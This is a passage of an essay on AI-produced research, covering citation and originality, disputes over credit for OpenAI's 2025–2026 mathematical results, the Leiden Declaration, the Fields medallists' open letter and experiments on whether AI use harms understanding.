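Readers might eventually treat a system's name as they treat an author's, but the system would have to earn its reputation differently. A researcher risks her reputation with every paper, so she holds back the weak ones. A model's name can appear on anything its users ask for, and those users decide what to discard.

The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schwitzgebel's argument, recalled a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. This is one person's recollection of a private conversation, but it illustrates why a model's name alone is weak evidence of a paper's quality. A reader who opened one of the 1,000 papers at random would have about a 1% chance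 of finding a good one, while a reader who received only the ten would think the same model was superb.

A useful reputation would therefore belong to a particular version of a model together with whoever selects its papers, and the record would have to include the rejected papers. In one small example, a model produced a complete draft of Contaldi's paper in under four hours, with about 60 interventions from him, and he estimates the work would otherwise have taken at least a week. A reader who believes the results without rerunning the analysis is probably relying more on Contaldi's standing as a physicist than on the model's. If other researchers checked 20 such papers, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, and found them sound, the model would begin to have some standing of its own.

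## Attribution and originality

A paper can present somebody else's idea as new even if it is correct and its author can defend every line. This matters a great deal to a reader who looks to the references to judge how much the paper adds or who deserves the next grant, though it may not matter to one who only wants to know whether the result is true.

### What a citation does

Radu and Rocher (2026), in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models*, point out that besides giving credit, citations place a claim within existing research and let other people scrutinise it.

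Suppose an engineer writes in a report on an iron bridge that salt spray doubles the rate of corrosion, and cites a laboratory study. The citation credits the people who did the study. It also shows the reader which body of research the figure comes from and lets her check the study, where she might find that the laboratory tested steel rather than iron. It marks the figure as borrowed, which helps her see which of the report's claims are new. Without the citation, the figure would be just as accurate, but the reader couldn't trace it, check it against the study, or tell that it was borrowed.

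Radu and Rocher add that careless citation hurts some people more than others. Research led by women gets fewer citations than comparable research led by men, and innovative work by beginners and under-represented groups often gets fewer than the follow-up work of established researchers. They fear that LLMs will deprive these researchers of more credit. The study of 2.1 million preprints by Kusumegi and colleagues offers some evidence to the contrary. It also found that authors who adopted LLMs cited a more varied literature, including newer and less cited work, though that doesn't show that they cited the right papers.

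LLMs have difficulty supplying the right citation. The mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, explains that a model has no record of which documents supported the words it produces. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, adds that an answer may draw on training text, retrieved pages, databases and the output of programs, so it may have no single origin. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) argues that papers should not list as authors all the mathematicians whose work went into the training data. That seems right, and readers could do nothing with such a list. But a paper should still cite the specific sources it draws on, such as an earlier paper whose argument it uses.

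### Three grades of originality

A schoolgirl who works out that she can add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing the first with the last has done something original, although mathematicians have known the trick for centuries. Her idea is new to its author. A result is new to the record if nobody has published it before. And work can be new in method even when the result is old. In 1949 Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published elementary proofs of the prime number theorem, which describes how the primes thin out among larger numbers. Other mathematicians had proved it in 1896 with more advanced tools. (Selberg and Erdős also fell out over the credit.)

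Someone who gets an unfamiliar answer from an LLM can easily assume that it is original, but to know, she has to establish that no earlier version exists. Suppose a search finds an earlier version 80% of the time when there is one. If 30% of the model's apparently new results are already in the literature, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that a given result is old to about 8%. If 70% are, the same search lowers it only to about 32%. So to interpret an unsuccessful search, she needs some idea of how often the model repeats old results, and Mossel thinks outsiders have no way to find that out.

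### Reasoning or plagiarism

Mossel contrasts two accounts of what LLMs do in science. In the first, they draw new conclusions from the enormous public literature they have absorbed. In the second, they plagiarize by reproducing and recombining other people's work without attribution. He accepts that the plagiarism charge doesn't apply when a model cites its sources correctly.

A lemma from an AI model could be evidence of originality or of copying, depending on whether the training data contain a near-duplicate. Outsiders can't search most of those data, and a search could miss an earlier version in another language or notation. Developers also keep updating their models, so an attempt to reproduce the result may use a different model. They seldom publish the full transcript, so outsiders can't tell how many of the ideas came from the user's prompts.

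Nobody has to lie for misattribution to happen. Mossel says that models are typically careful not to call a derivation their own discovery. Asked about it, they report that they could not find the result by searching, and the user then declares it new. (He discloses that he used Claude and Gemini to write his paper.)

He concludes that claims of LLM reasoning fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test that a scientific claim must be refutable by evidence. This goes a little too far, because anyone can refute a claim of novelty by producing the earlier paper. Closed training data do make such a claim difficult to confirm. The two accounts also leave out the cases in between, such as a proof that joins two published theorems with a step nobody had thought of. A near-duplicate in the training data wouldn't prove copying, since a model might have reached the same argument without it.

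People can often decide who deserves credit without knowing how the model works. A mathematician who independently rediscovers a lemma still has to cite the earlier paper once she knows about it. Similarly, a reader can compare a manuscript with earlier work and see whether it cites that work fairly, even without knowing where the model got the idea.

To tell whether a model reasoned or copied, Mossel asks developers to release the training code, the full training data in searchable form, the model itself and the complete transcript. He thinks the data matter most. No major commercial model comes with its training data, though IBM has released the data for its Granite models. He also suggests comparing how well models answer questions about older and newer knowledge. With an open model, researchers could test for copying more directly by removing the suspected source and everything that repeats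 it from the data, retraining the model and giving it the same problem. If the model still found the argument, it had not needed to copy it. Retraining a large model would be extremely expensive.

### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom objected that the post badly misrepresented what had happened. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained solutions. Weil deleted the post.

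This case is settled because the papers were public. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search and had correctly attributed the solutions by returning the papers. A person then presented the search results as a discovery.

### The ten results of August 2026

The main complaints about the ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 concern two of them. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the announcement originally described problems with "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". OpenAI later changed the wording.

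One manuscript improves the upper limit on how tightly equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. On its second page, it presents as its first innovation the use of the Mellin transform, a way of rewriting a function, on the functions that mathematicians use to prove such limits. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Stephen Miller (2026) objected that he and a collaborator had published this idea in 2016. Their paper was the first hit when he typed the obvious words into Google.

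He wrote on 3 August that the manuscript did not cite the paper. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *ThanksNOTgiving*, the manuscript does cite the paper once, for a preliminary step. OpenAI revised the manuscript on 6 August, according to Weisstein's *Soficity Conjecture*, so the two writers may have read different versions.

There is good public evidence that the idea was not new, but Miller's further claims are allegations. He told Scientific American that OpenAI had acted deliberately and that the problem seemed "completely systematic", but he had stopped checking after the second page. In his own statement, however, he preferred to think the model was incapable of finding the right citations. He also praised the main result and compared OpenAI to an academic who plagiarises "less-critical details" of a stunning discovery, whereas the magazine says the proof depends on Miller's argument.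 OpenAI told the magazine that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. Miller had received no reply from the company by 16 August.

The other result concerns groups, which are sets of operations that can follow one another, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if ways of shuffling a finite set can approximate any finite part of the group's multiplication table as closely as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that wasn't sofic, until OpenAI's model Astra produced a proof that one exists.

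This proof appears to cite its sources properly, although Scientific American groups it with the other as a failure to do so. The Rényi Institute (2026), which employs the mathematician Gábor Kun, wrote on 4 August that the manuscript names its two main inputs, a theorem by Kun and another by Kun and Andreas Thom. The institute has good reason to stress Kun's part, so its statement that he was credited is fairly strong evidence. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge also thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas, but he criticised the company's publicity for ignoring recent progress.

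According to the Rényi Institute, Kun had shown how to break certain networks into well-connected pieces, and Kun and Thom had shown what follows from a good approximation on a single piece. Astra's proof added a way to match the pieces with one another and extract one approximation to which the Kun–Thom theorem applies. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Weisstein lists several later papers on non-sofic groups, including one by Kun and Thom themselves. Specialists are therefore treating the result as previously unknown, and the method of at least one step also seems new.

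According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*, Thom has since separately alleged that OpenAI gave him a misleading answer about whether his private ChatGPT sessions had gone into the training data. OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts when the article appeared.

A bad write-up can also hide what is new. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the manuscript on another of the ten results explains routine preparation at length, then introduces the crucial step in its fourth section as if it were obvious. He asked whether other experts found the calculations familiar. OpenAI published the model's reconstructions of how it found each proof, but these were written afterwards and aren't the transcript that Mossel asks for.

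### Buckmaster, Alpöge and OpenAI

In September the dispute was about unpublished work. By 2023 Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down if an outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine explains that they combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but the resulting force was too irregular for the Navier–Stokes prize problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, then used models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, to get a breakdown in the Euler equations with a smooth force. They announced their result late on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

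The two sides agree on several points. OpenAI says it started work on 1 September after hearing a rumour, which it later linked to the pair, and it acknowledges the pair's priority on the Euler problem with a force. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas behind his approach. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called them the heroes of the story.

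Buckmaster has raised the possibility that OpenAI's model learned from the drafts he and Alpöge put into Codex throughout their project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* says he accused OpenAI of copying the pair's unusual approach. But in his own statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, he says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

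OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it gave all four official versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which could explain why some tried an outside force. Its agents had first solved an Euler problem without an outside force. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes chief executive Sam Altman as writing that the two approaches "appear to be different".

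OpenAI first said that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. A day later, Smithsonian Magazine reports, it said Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not possibly have influenced the system. That period includes the pair's breakthrough in August, but Buckmaster says they had been working for most of the past year, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. The denial therefore leaves open whether OpenAI trained on Buckmaster's earlier prompts or on Alpöge's, though this isn't evidence that it did.

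Accounts of the private talks conflict too. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge removed from authorship and asked why Buckmaster would "ruin" his career by going public. In TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he was discussing who could write up OpenAI's own proof, and he apologises for the career remark. TNW says no independent process has tested either account. It lists three facts that would settle the question about data: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

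Even if OpenAI never used the drafts, it benefited from the rumour. Someone who hears that a famous problem has been solved learns that a solution is probably within reach, and OpenAI then spent millions of dollars on this one. Reference lists don't normally cover this kind of debt, but authors can acknowledge it in words, as OpenAI did.

The law may not do much to protect the ideas researchers share with AI models. In *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, the law student Audrey Im (2026) notes that copyright doesn't protect ideas or methods. Trade secret law might, but not if a court decides that a researcher gave up secrecy by typing her work into a company's model. For now, researchers depend largely on the terms of their accounts. Axios reports that OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, while users of personal accounts have to opt out of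 training.

### Findings shared with a model

A similar dispute could arise in laboratory science. Suppose an AI company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a university group replies that it had studied the system for years and shared its findings with the model. Both statements could be true, and neither would show how much the model contributed.

If the group's findings were in the conversation that led to the discovery, a transcript would show what the model received and what it added, and nobody would need to search the training data. If the group had shared them in separate conversations, the question would be much the same as Buckmaster's. In either case, "helped discover" would be vague. It could mean that the model identified the system or that it interpreted results others had already obtained.

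### Would AI make the humanities safer and duller?

These disputes are about single results, but a whole literature can also become less original. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argues that if AI writes many of the papers in the humanities, safe, technical and insular articles will probably dominate the literature even more than they do now and crowd out radically innovative scholarship. He bases this on what academic publishing rewards and what LLMs will soon be able to do.

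This could happen even if every AI paper were accurate and people wrote as much radical work as before. Suppose a journal has 50 places a year and receives 450 safe papers and 50 radical ones. If it accepts both kinds at the same rate, it publishes five radical papers. If AI then triples the number of safe papers to 1,350 and the journal still has 50 places, it will publish about two radical papers.

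Others expect a similar loss for different reasons. *The Ghost of the Author* argues that academic metrics already reward standardised writing, which AI reproduces perfectly. In *Perils of the New Armchair Scholarship*, the historian Dan Cohen (2026) compares academics who rely too heavily on AI to 19th-century scholars who wrote about the world without engaging deeply with it. By contrast, *In the AI era, the human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, published in Times Higher Education, argues that the humanities are no exception to AI-assisted discovery, because researchers keep the same intellectual responsibilities whatever tools they use. This doesn't address Metcalf's worry about the literature as a whole, because a conscientious author can still write a safe paper.

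In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had specialists in language technology rate research ideas without knowing whether a person or an LLM had written them. The specialists rated the LLM's ideas as more novel than those of human experts, but only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated were distinct. In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. Ratings of the LLM's ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ones, and the LLM's lead disappeared.

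Some of the apparent novelty may also come from reviewers not recognising old work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work.

High average ratings are compatible with Metcalf's prediction, because radical work lies at the extreme. Suppose originality scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and papers scoring above 80 count as radical. About one paper in 740 would then be radical. If AI raised the average to 53 but narrowed the standard deviation to 7, only about one in 17,000 would be.

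In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than research done without AI. Much of the AI-assisted research used older kinds of AI to analyse data, and none of these studies measured the humanities, so they are only indirect evidence for Metcalf.

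The mathematical results are evidence against the claim that AI can only repeat what is safe. After an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, mathematicians wrote at least five papers developing the work further, according to OpenAI. Bloom, who had corrected Weil's claim seven months earlier, is an author of one of them. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes the unit-distance disproof as a novel combination of ideas from different areas. It suggests that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge found with an Anthropic model, may be a different kind of result because it is remarkably simple and doesn't depend on a long proof.

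These successes are weaker evidence about whether radical work would get published in the humanities. Mathematicians can check a counterexample, so it can convince them however strange it looks, whereas a radical reading of a novel has to persuade referees who may prefer a competent paper on a familiar question. The journal in the example above could keep its five radical papers by reserving places for them, but only if its editors could recognise them.

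## Understanding: what a correct answer leaves out

A result can be correct, new and properly credited without helping anyone see why it is true. Understanding means seeing why something is true and being able to use it in new cases.

If you add up the odd numbers from 1, the total is always a square. For example, 1 + 3 + 5 is 9, and adding 7 makes 16. A student who reads this in a textbook knows it. Another student lays out nine coins in three rows of three. To get four rows of four, she has to add three coins along one side, three along another and one in the corner, which makes seven. A square with sides of n coins always needs n + n + 1 more to reach the next size, and that is always the next odd number, so she can see that the pattern will never fail. She can also try the idea on cubes and find that a cube with sides of n blocks needs 3n² + 3n + 1 more, which the first student couldn't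 work out from the textbook's sentence.

### An oracle that gives no reasons

Suppose an oracle correctly answers "true" or "false" to every open question but never gives a reason. An engineer would find it very useful. She could ask whether an old bridge will carry lorries for another ten years, and act on the answer. She could even use it to design a new bridge. If she lists a million designs, asks whether the cheapest safe one is in the first half, and keeps halving what remains, she will find it in 20 questions. But someone who understands bridges has to write the list. And if the oracle says the old bridge won't last, she can ask only about repairs she has thought of.

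A mathematician would gain something too. Many papers prove that a result holds if the Riemann hypothesis is true, so if the oracle confirmed the hypothesis, she would know that all those results hold. She could also stop trying to prove false conjectures. But people usually solve a hard problem by finding a new method, which they can then use on other problems, and the oracle would give her only the answer.

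A mathematician with a machine that correctly answers yes-or-no questions could get a proof in Lean by asking about one character at a time. If Lean proofs use about 100 different characters, seven questions are enough to identify each one. Lean's kernel would accept the finished proof, but she might still not understand why the theorem is true.

*Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, an article from *The Economist* reprinted in the Hindustan Times, notes that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper has little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide with a discovery.

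### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He refused to start from the question of how they prove theorems, because it assumes that progress consists of proving them. He thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial mostly because people who knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand it. He compared them to a beginner who prints out the first 10,000 primes and finds that she didn't really want the list.

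Thurston supported this with observations of how mathematicians think and talk. He gave seven ways of thinking about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a curve, a speed, and what the curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. Much of the difference between them disappears in the formal definition. He also noticed that a specialist can often explain a new theorem to a close colleague in minutes. Explaining it in a talk takes an hour, and explaining it in a paper takes 15 or 20 pages, which colleagues need hours or days to read. On paper the author can't draw, gesture or see where the reader is lost, and a proof written for a kernel leaves out still more.

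*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote the essay without its context. Thurston was defending his own work after Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn criticised mathematicians who announce insights without complete proofs, and used one of his results as an example. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they answered that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. This is a fair objection, since a hint that was enough for Thurston could leave an ordinary reader unable to use the result safely. It is a reason to want complete proofs as well as explanations, but it doesn't show that a proof is enough if nobody can learn from it.

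### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others met at Leiden University to discuss the automation of mathematics. A smaller group then wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which came out on 2 June 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. More than 3,000 people had signed it by late July, according to Gowers's *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*. The declaration lists five values and a threat to each.

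| Value | Threat from AI |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and show why a result is true | Plausible but wrong arguments, and formal proofs that don't match the intended claim, overload reviewers |
| Specific authors take credit for results and responsibility for their correctness | Models use published work without citing it, and some developers obtained that work improperly |
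| Anyone can in principle follow and verify an argument without private knowledge or equipment | Institutions may reward the use of AI for its own sake, to the disadvantage of people who lack access or refuse to use it |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before mathematicians can evaluate them |
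| Communities of mathematicians develop understanding and judgement, and choose their own questions | Companies may steer research towards questions that suit AI, and broader understanding may be lost for good |

The third threat doesn't match its value as well as the others match theirs, because rewarding people for using AI wouldn't by itself make their proofs harder to verify.

Understanding is part of the declaration's first and last values. The declaration doesn't rank it above the others, but some supporters do. Michael Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze took the same view in an endorsement quoted in *End of Civilization News*.

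One of the group's suggestions is that mathematical organisations could require a human description of the central arguments in any result that an automated tool produces. This would help with the oracle's proof.

### The medallists' letter

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medallists published an open letter centred on understanding. One of them posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The medallists reason roughly as follows.

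1. The primary goal of mathematics is conceptual understanding and insight. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal and a proxy for having reached it.
2. The proxy used to work. Solving a famous problem took new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed, simplified and taught until students could learn them from a textbook.
3. AI can now solve such problems without this process, and companies race to solve them in order to measure their models.
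4. Ideas and students develop slowly, through contact between people, and an AI's ideas will not become part of mathematics unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.
5. So solutions can now accumulate without understanding, and producing them faster and faster could destroy the ground from which new ideas would have grown.
6. The goals of the AI companies are therefore severely misaligned with those of mathematicians.

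The medallists accept that AI could also speed up real understanding. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Terence Tao had been optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

The second and third steps are convincing. A solution is no longer a sure sign of insight, for much the same reason that polished prose is no longer a sign of careful thought. The fifth step needs more support, because mathematicians could keep studying a problem after a machine has solved it.

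They don't always do so, however. Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, gives an example from before AI. Every finite group breaks down into finite simple groups, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify all the finite simple groups, and in 1983 he declared it complete, although two other mathematicians needed another two decades to finish one case. Calegari thinks this success reduced interest in the field. Most mathematicians turned to other things, even though good questions remained, such as why an enormous group called the Monster exists.

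Calegari is hopeful. He thinks solving every problem in his own area, the Langlands program, would not finish number theory, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. But he says mathematicians will have to treat solved subjects as open to further investigation and give jobs to people who do that work.

### Replies from Gowers, Nguyen and Doğan

Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but he did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, mainly rejects the first premise. Some mathematicians want above all to understand, and solve problems as a means to that. Others want above all to solve problems, and see understanding as the means. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have people all along this spectrum, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of them, including himself, that their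 temperament is wrong. (He discloses that he has contacts at OpenAI and early access to some of its models, but says the company has never paid him.)

If Gowers is right, the letter describes the goal of some mathematicians, not of mathematics as a whole. But the machines can still be bad news for mathematicians with other goals. Someone who wants a problem solved can welcome a solution from anywhere, but someone who wants to solve it herself loses her chance to be first when a machine solves it. She may even lose more than a colleague who wants to understand the problem, since the colleague can still study the machine's proof.

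Hugo Duminil-Copin, who did sign, compared AI solutions to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest instead of letting them climb it. The person dropped there gets the same view as the climber, so the comparison better illustrates what people gain from the effort than what they understand, though the two are connected. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes by writing out the differences between successive cubes (7, 19, 37 and so on). He noticed that the differences between these go up in equal steps. He got no nearer to a proof, but when teachers later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

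Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts the first premise. But in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that the medallists' objections will weaken with time, because what counts as understanding has always changed. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Mathematicians also use theorems every day whose proofs they haven't digested. An expert understands selected parts of her subject and relies on the rest, so Nguyen thinks that building on a formally verified AI proof extends what she can do without taking anything away. Finding longitude at sea was once a great scientific problem, and few people regret that satellites now do it for us.

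This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that a person must understand every theorem she uses. But when the classification was finished, somebody had understood each part, as somebody had among Hardwig's 99 physicists. If a model writes a proof and a kernel checks it, perhaps nobody has understood any of it. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon also set out to rewrite the proof of the classification, which suggests that they thought relying on it was not enough. A navigator only wants to know where the ship is, so the comparison with satellites suits engineers better than mathematicians.

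Levent Doğan, whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's, agrees that understanding matters more than results. He complains that universities have spent decades counting papers, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very efficient at producing what mathematicians chose to reward. *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era* (Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue, 2026) similarly suggests that if mathematicians can't separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing ability, the difficulty may lie in how they think of the work. Mathematicians are therefore partly responsible for the problem, but that doesn't refute the letter.

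### Good papers, or people who think well

Philosophers had a similar argument on the blog Leiter Reports in August 2026. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Daniel Kaufman objected to colleagues who treat philosophy as a way to accumulate important truths, so that it doesn't matter who or what finds them. He argued that philosophy will never accumulate such truths, because philosophers have disagreed for millennia about free will, morality and knowledge, and theories keep coming back after they are supposedly refuted. He thinks philosophy is much more like literature than science, so it matters whose ideas they are and how that person expresses them. He also sees arguing with other people as part of the work, which a philosopher alone with a chatbot gives up.

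Several readers thought he had underestimated what philosophy has achieved. David Wallace pointed out that whether matter consists of atoms was once a philosophical question. Once people make enough progress on such a question, it becomes part of science, and philosophy keeps only the unsettled ones. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argued that philosophers accumulate another kind of result by finding out which arguments fail and why, and expected AI to be very good at this. These replies seem right, but they leave open what the results are for.

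Wallace illustrated that question with *Elbow Room*, Daniel Dennett's book on free will. Is the book valuable mostly for what it did for its readers, few of whom ever met Dennett, or for the process by which he came to write it? If it is valuable mostly for what it did for readers, an AI could in principle produce something as valuable, though Wallace doesn't expect one to do so soon. Mitchell-Yellin answered that a work can have one value for its author and another for its readers. So an author who refuses to use AI and a reader who doesn't care how the author worked may not be disagreeing.

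Eva, Hadsell and Huitt hold that philosophy journals exist to spread excellent work, whoever wrote it. Suppose a model writes an excellent paper on free will. People who work through its argument may think better afterwards, so even an editor who cares only about how well people think has a reason to publish it. But a student who hands in the same paper has skipped the practice the assignment was meant to give her. A department could consistently assign the paper as reading and forbid students to have a model write their own papers.

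It is harder to say what professional philosophers should do, because they learn by writing too. If AI papers took most of the places in journals, fewer people might get that practice, and fewer readers might be able to recognize an excellent paper. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published a paper written by AI and then decided to ban such submissions.

### Illusions of understanding

People can also fail to understand something without noticing. Psychologists have found that people think they know how a zip or a flush toilet works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI could produce three similar mistakes in science.

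In an illusion of explanatory depth, a researcher believes she understands something better than she does, perhaps because a model predicts it well. In an illusion of exploratory breadth, she believes she has considered every hypothesis when she has considered only those her tools can test. A psychologist who uses an LLM to imitate survey respondents might test 1,000 hypotheses in a week without noticing that they all concern what people say rather than what they do. In an illusion of objectivity, she believes a tool is neutral, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

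The imaginary oracle would be unlikely to give readers a false sense of understanding, since nobody could mistake a bare "true" for an explanation. But an LLM gives fluent reasons with its answers, and a reader who follows every sentence can easily feel that she has followed the argument even when she hasn't.

### What the experiments found

Messeri and Crockett offered an argument without measurements, but other researchers have since tested whether people who work with AI understand the result. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the version with hints raised them by 127%. On a later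 exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. Students who had used the version with hints did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them, then quizzed them on it. Those allowed to use an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the rest. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The assistant didn't save a statistically significant amount of time. Among the people who used it, those who asked conceptual questions or asked for explanations of the code tended to do much better on the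 quiz than those who had it write everything. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who did better may have been more careful learners to begin with.

AI can also increase understanding. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues compared a specially designed AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course. Each of the 194 students learned one topic with the tutor and another in class. On tests before and after, they gained more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. The researchers had given the tutor correct worked solutions and told it to guide students through them step by step, so the study isn't evidence about students who ask a general chatbot for the answer.

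Daniela Fernandes and colleagues studied this illusion in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* by giving 246 people 20 logic problems from a law school admission test, with ChatGPT to help. The participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. People also overestimate themselves without AI, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the whole error.

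Across these experiments, people learned less when the system did the work for them, and as much or more when it made them do the work. The participants were students and programmers, mostly using models that are now old, and they were tested soon afterwards. None of them was trying to understand a proof that no person had understood before.

### Whether AI can supply the explanation

Doğan questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at everything else. A model that can find a proof may also be able to explain it.

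In *If math is more than proof*, the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson (2026) describes what he calls a motivated explanation. A proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, but a motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after the reader has seen why it is needed. It also explains why the theorem was worth stating. Sanderson mentions one kind that Michael Nielsen calls "discovery fiction". It starts with a simple wrong idea and leads the reader to the right one by steps she could have taken herself.

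An explanation of this kind can be good even if it is a fiction and the model didn't find the proof that way. The student with the coins doesn't need to know how anyone first discovered the rule about odd numbers.

An explanation can still be wrong or misleading, and Sanderson expects that no program will ever check motivated explanations the way Lean checks proofs. But a reader can test an explanation by using it to make predictions. From the coins, the student can predict that the odd numbers up to 199 add up to 100², or 10,000, and then check the sum. If an explanation of an AI proof lets mathematicians predict which related statements are true, and Lean confirms the predictions, they have good evidence that they understood something. A researcher could test this by giving some mathematicians a proof alone and others the proof with a model's explanation, then comparing how well the two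 groups do on new problems.

Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, doubts that this would replace everything. He thinks the scarce skill is recognising which definitions and questions are worth building on, and that each person has to develop it for herself. "An oracle answers; a science explains," he writes. He says no system yet chooses its own concepts in this way, but he wouldn't bet against one learning to. Even then, people would have to judge whether its choices were good. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and others want universities to rely more on oral defences. An oral defence is a fairly direct way to find out whether a student has that judgement or has borrowed it.

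Even good explanations would take time to absorb. Suppose a model explained each of OpenAI's 372 families of results so well that a specialist could understand it in two days, and mathematicians wanted five people to understand each one. That would take 3,720 days, or about 17 years of one person's work. Several thousand mathematicians could easily share that work once, but not if a company released as many results every week. They would also need a reason to do it, since few departments would hire someone for understanding a machine's theorem. This is why Sanderson wants explanations to earn the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had.

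## Advice: competence, honesty and whose interests are served

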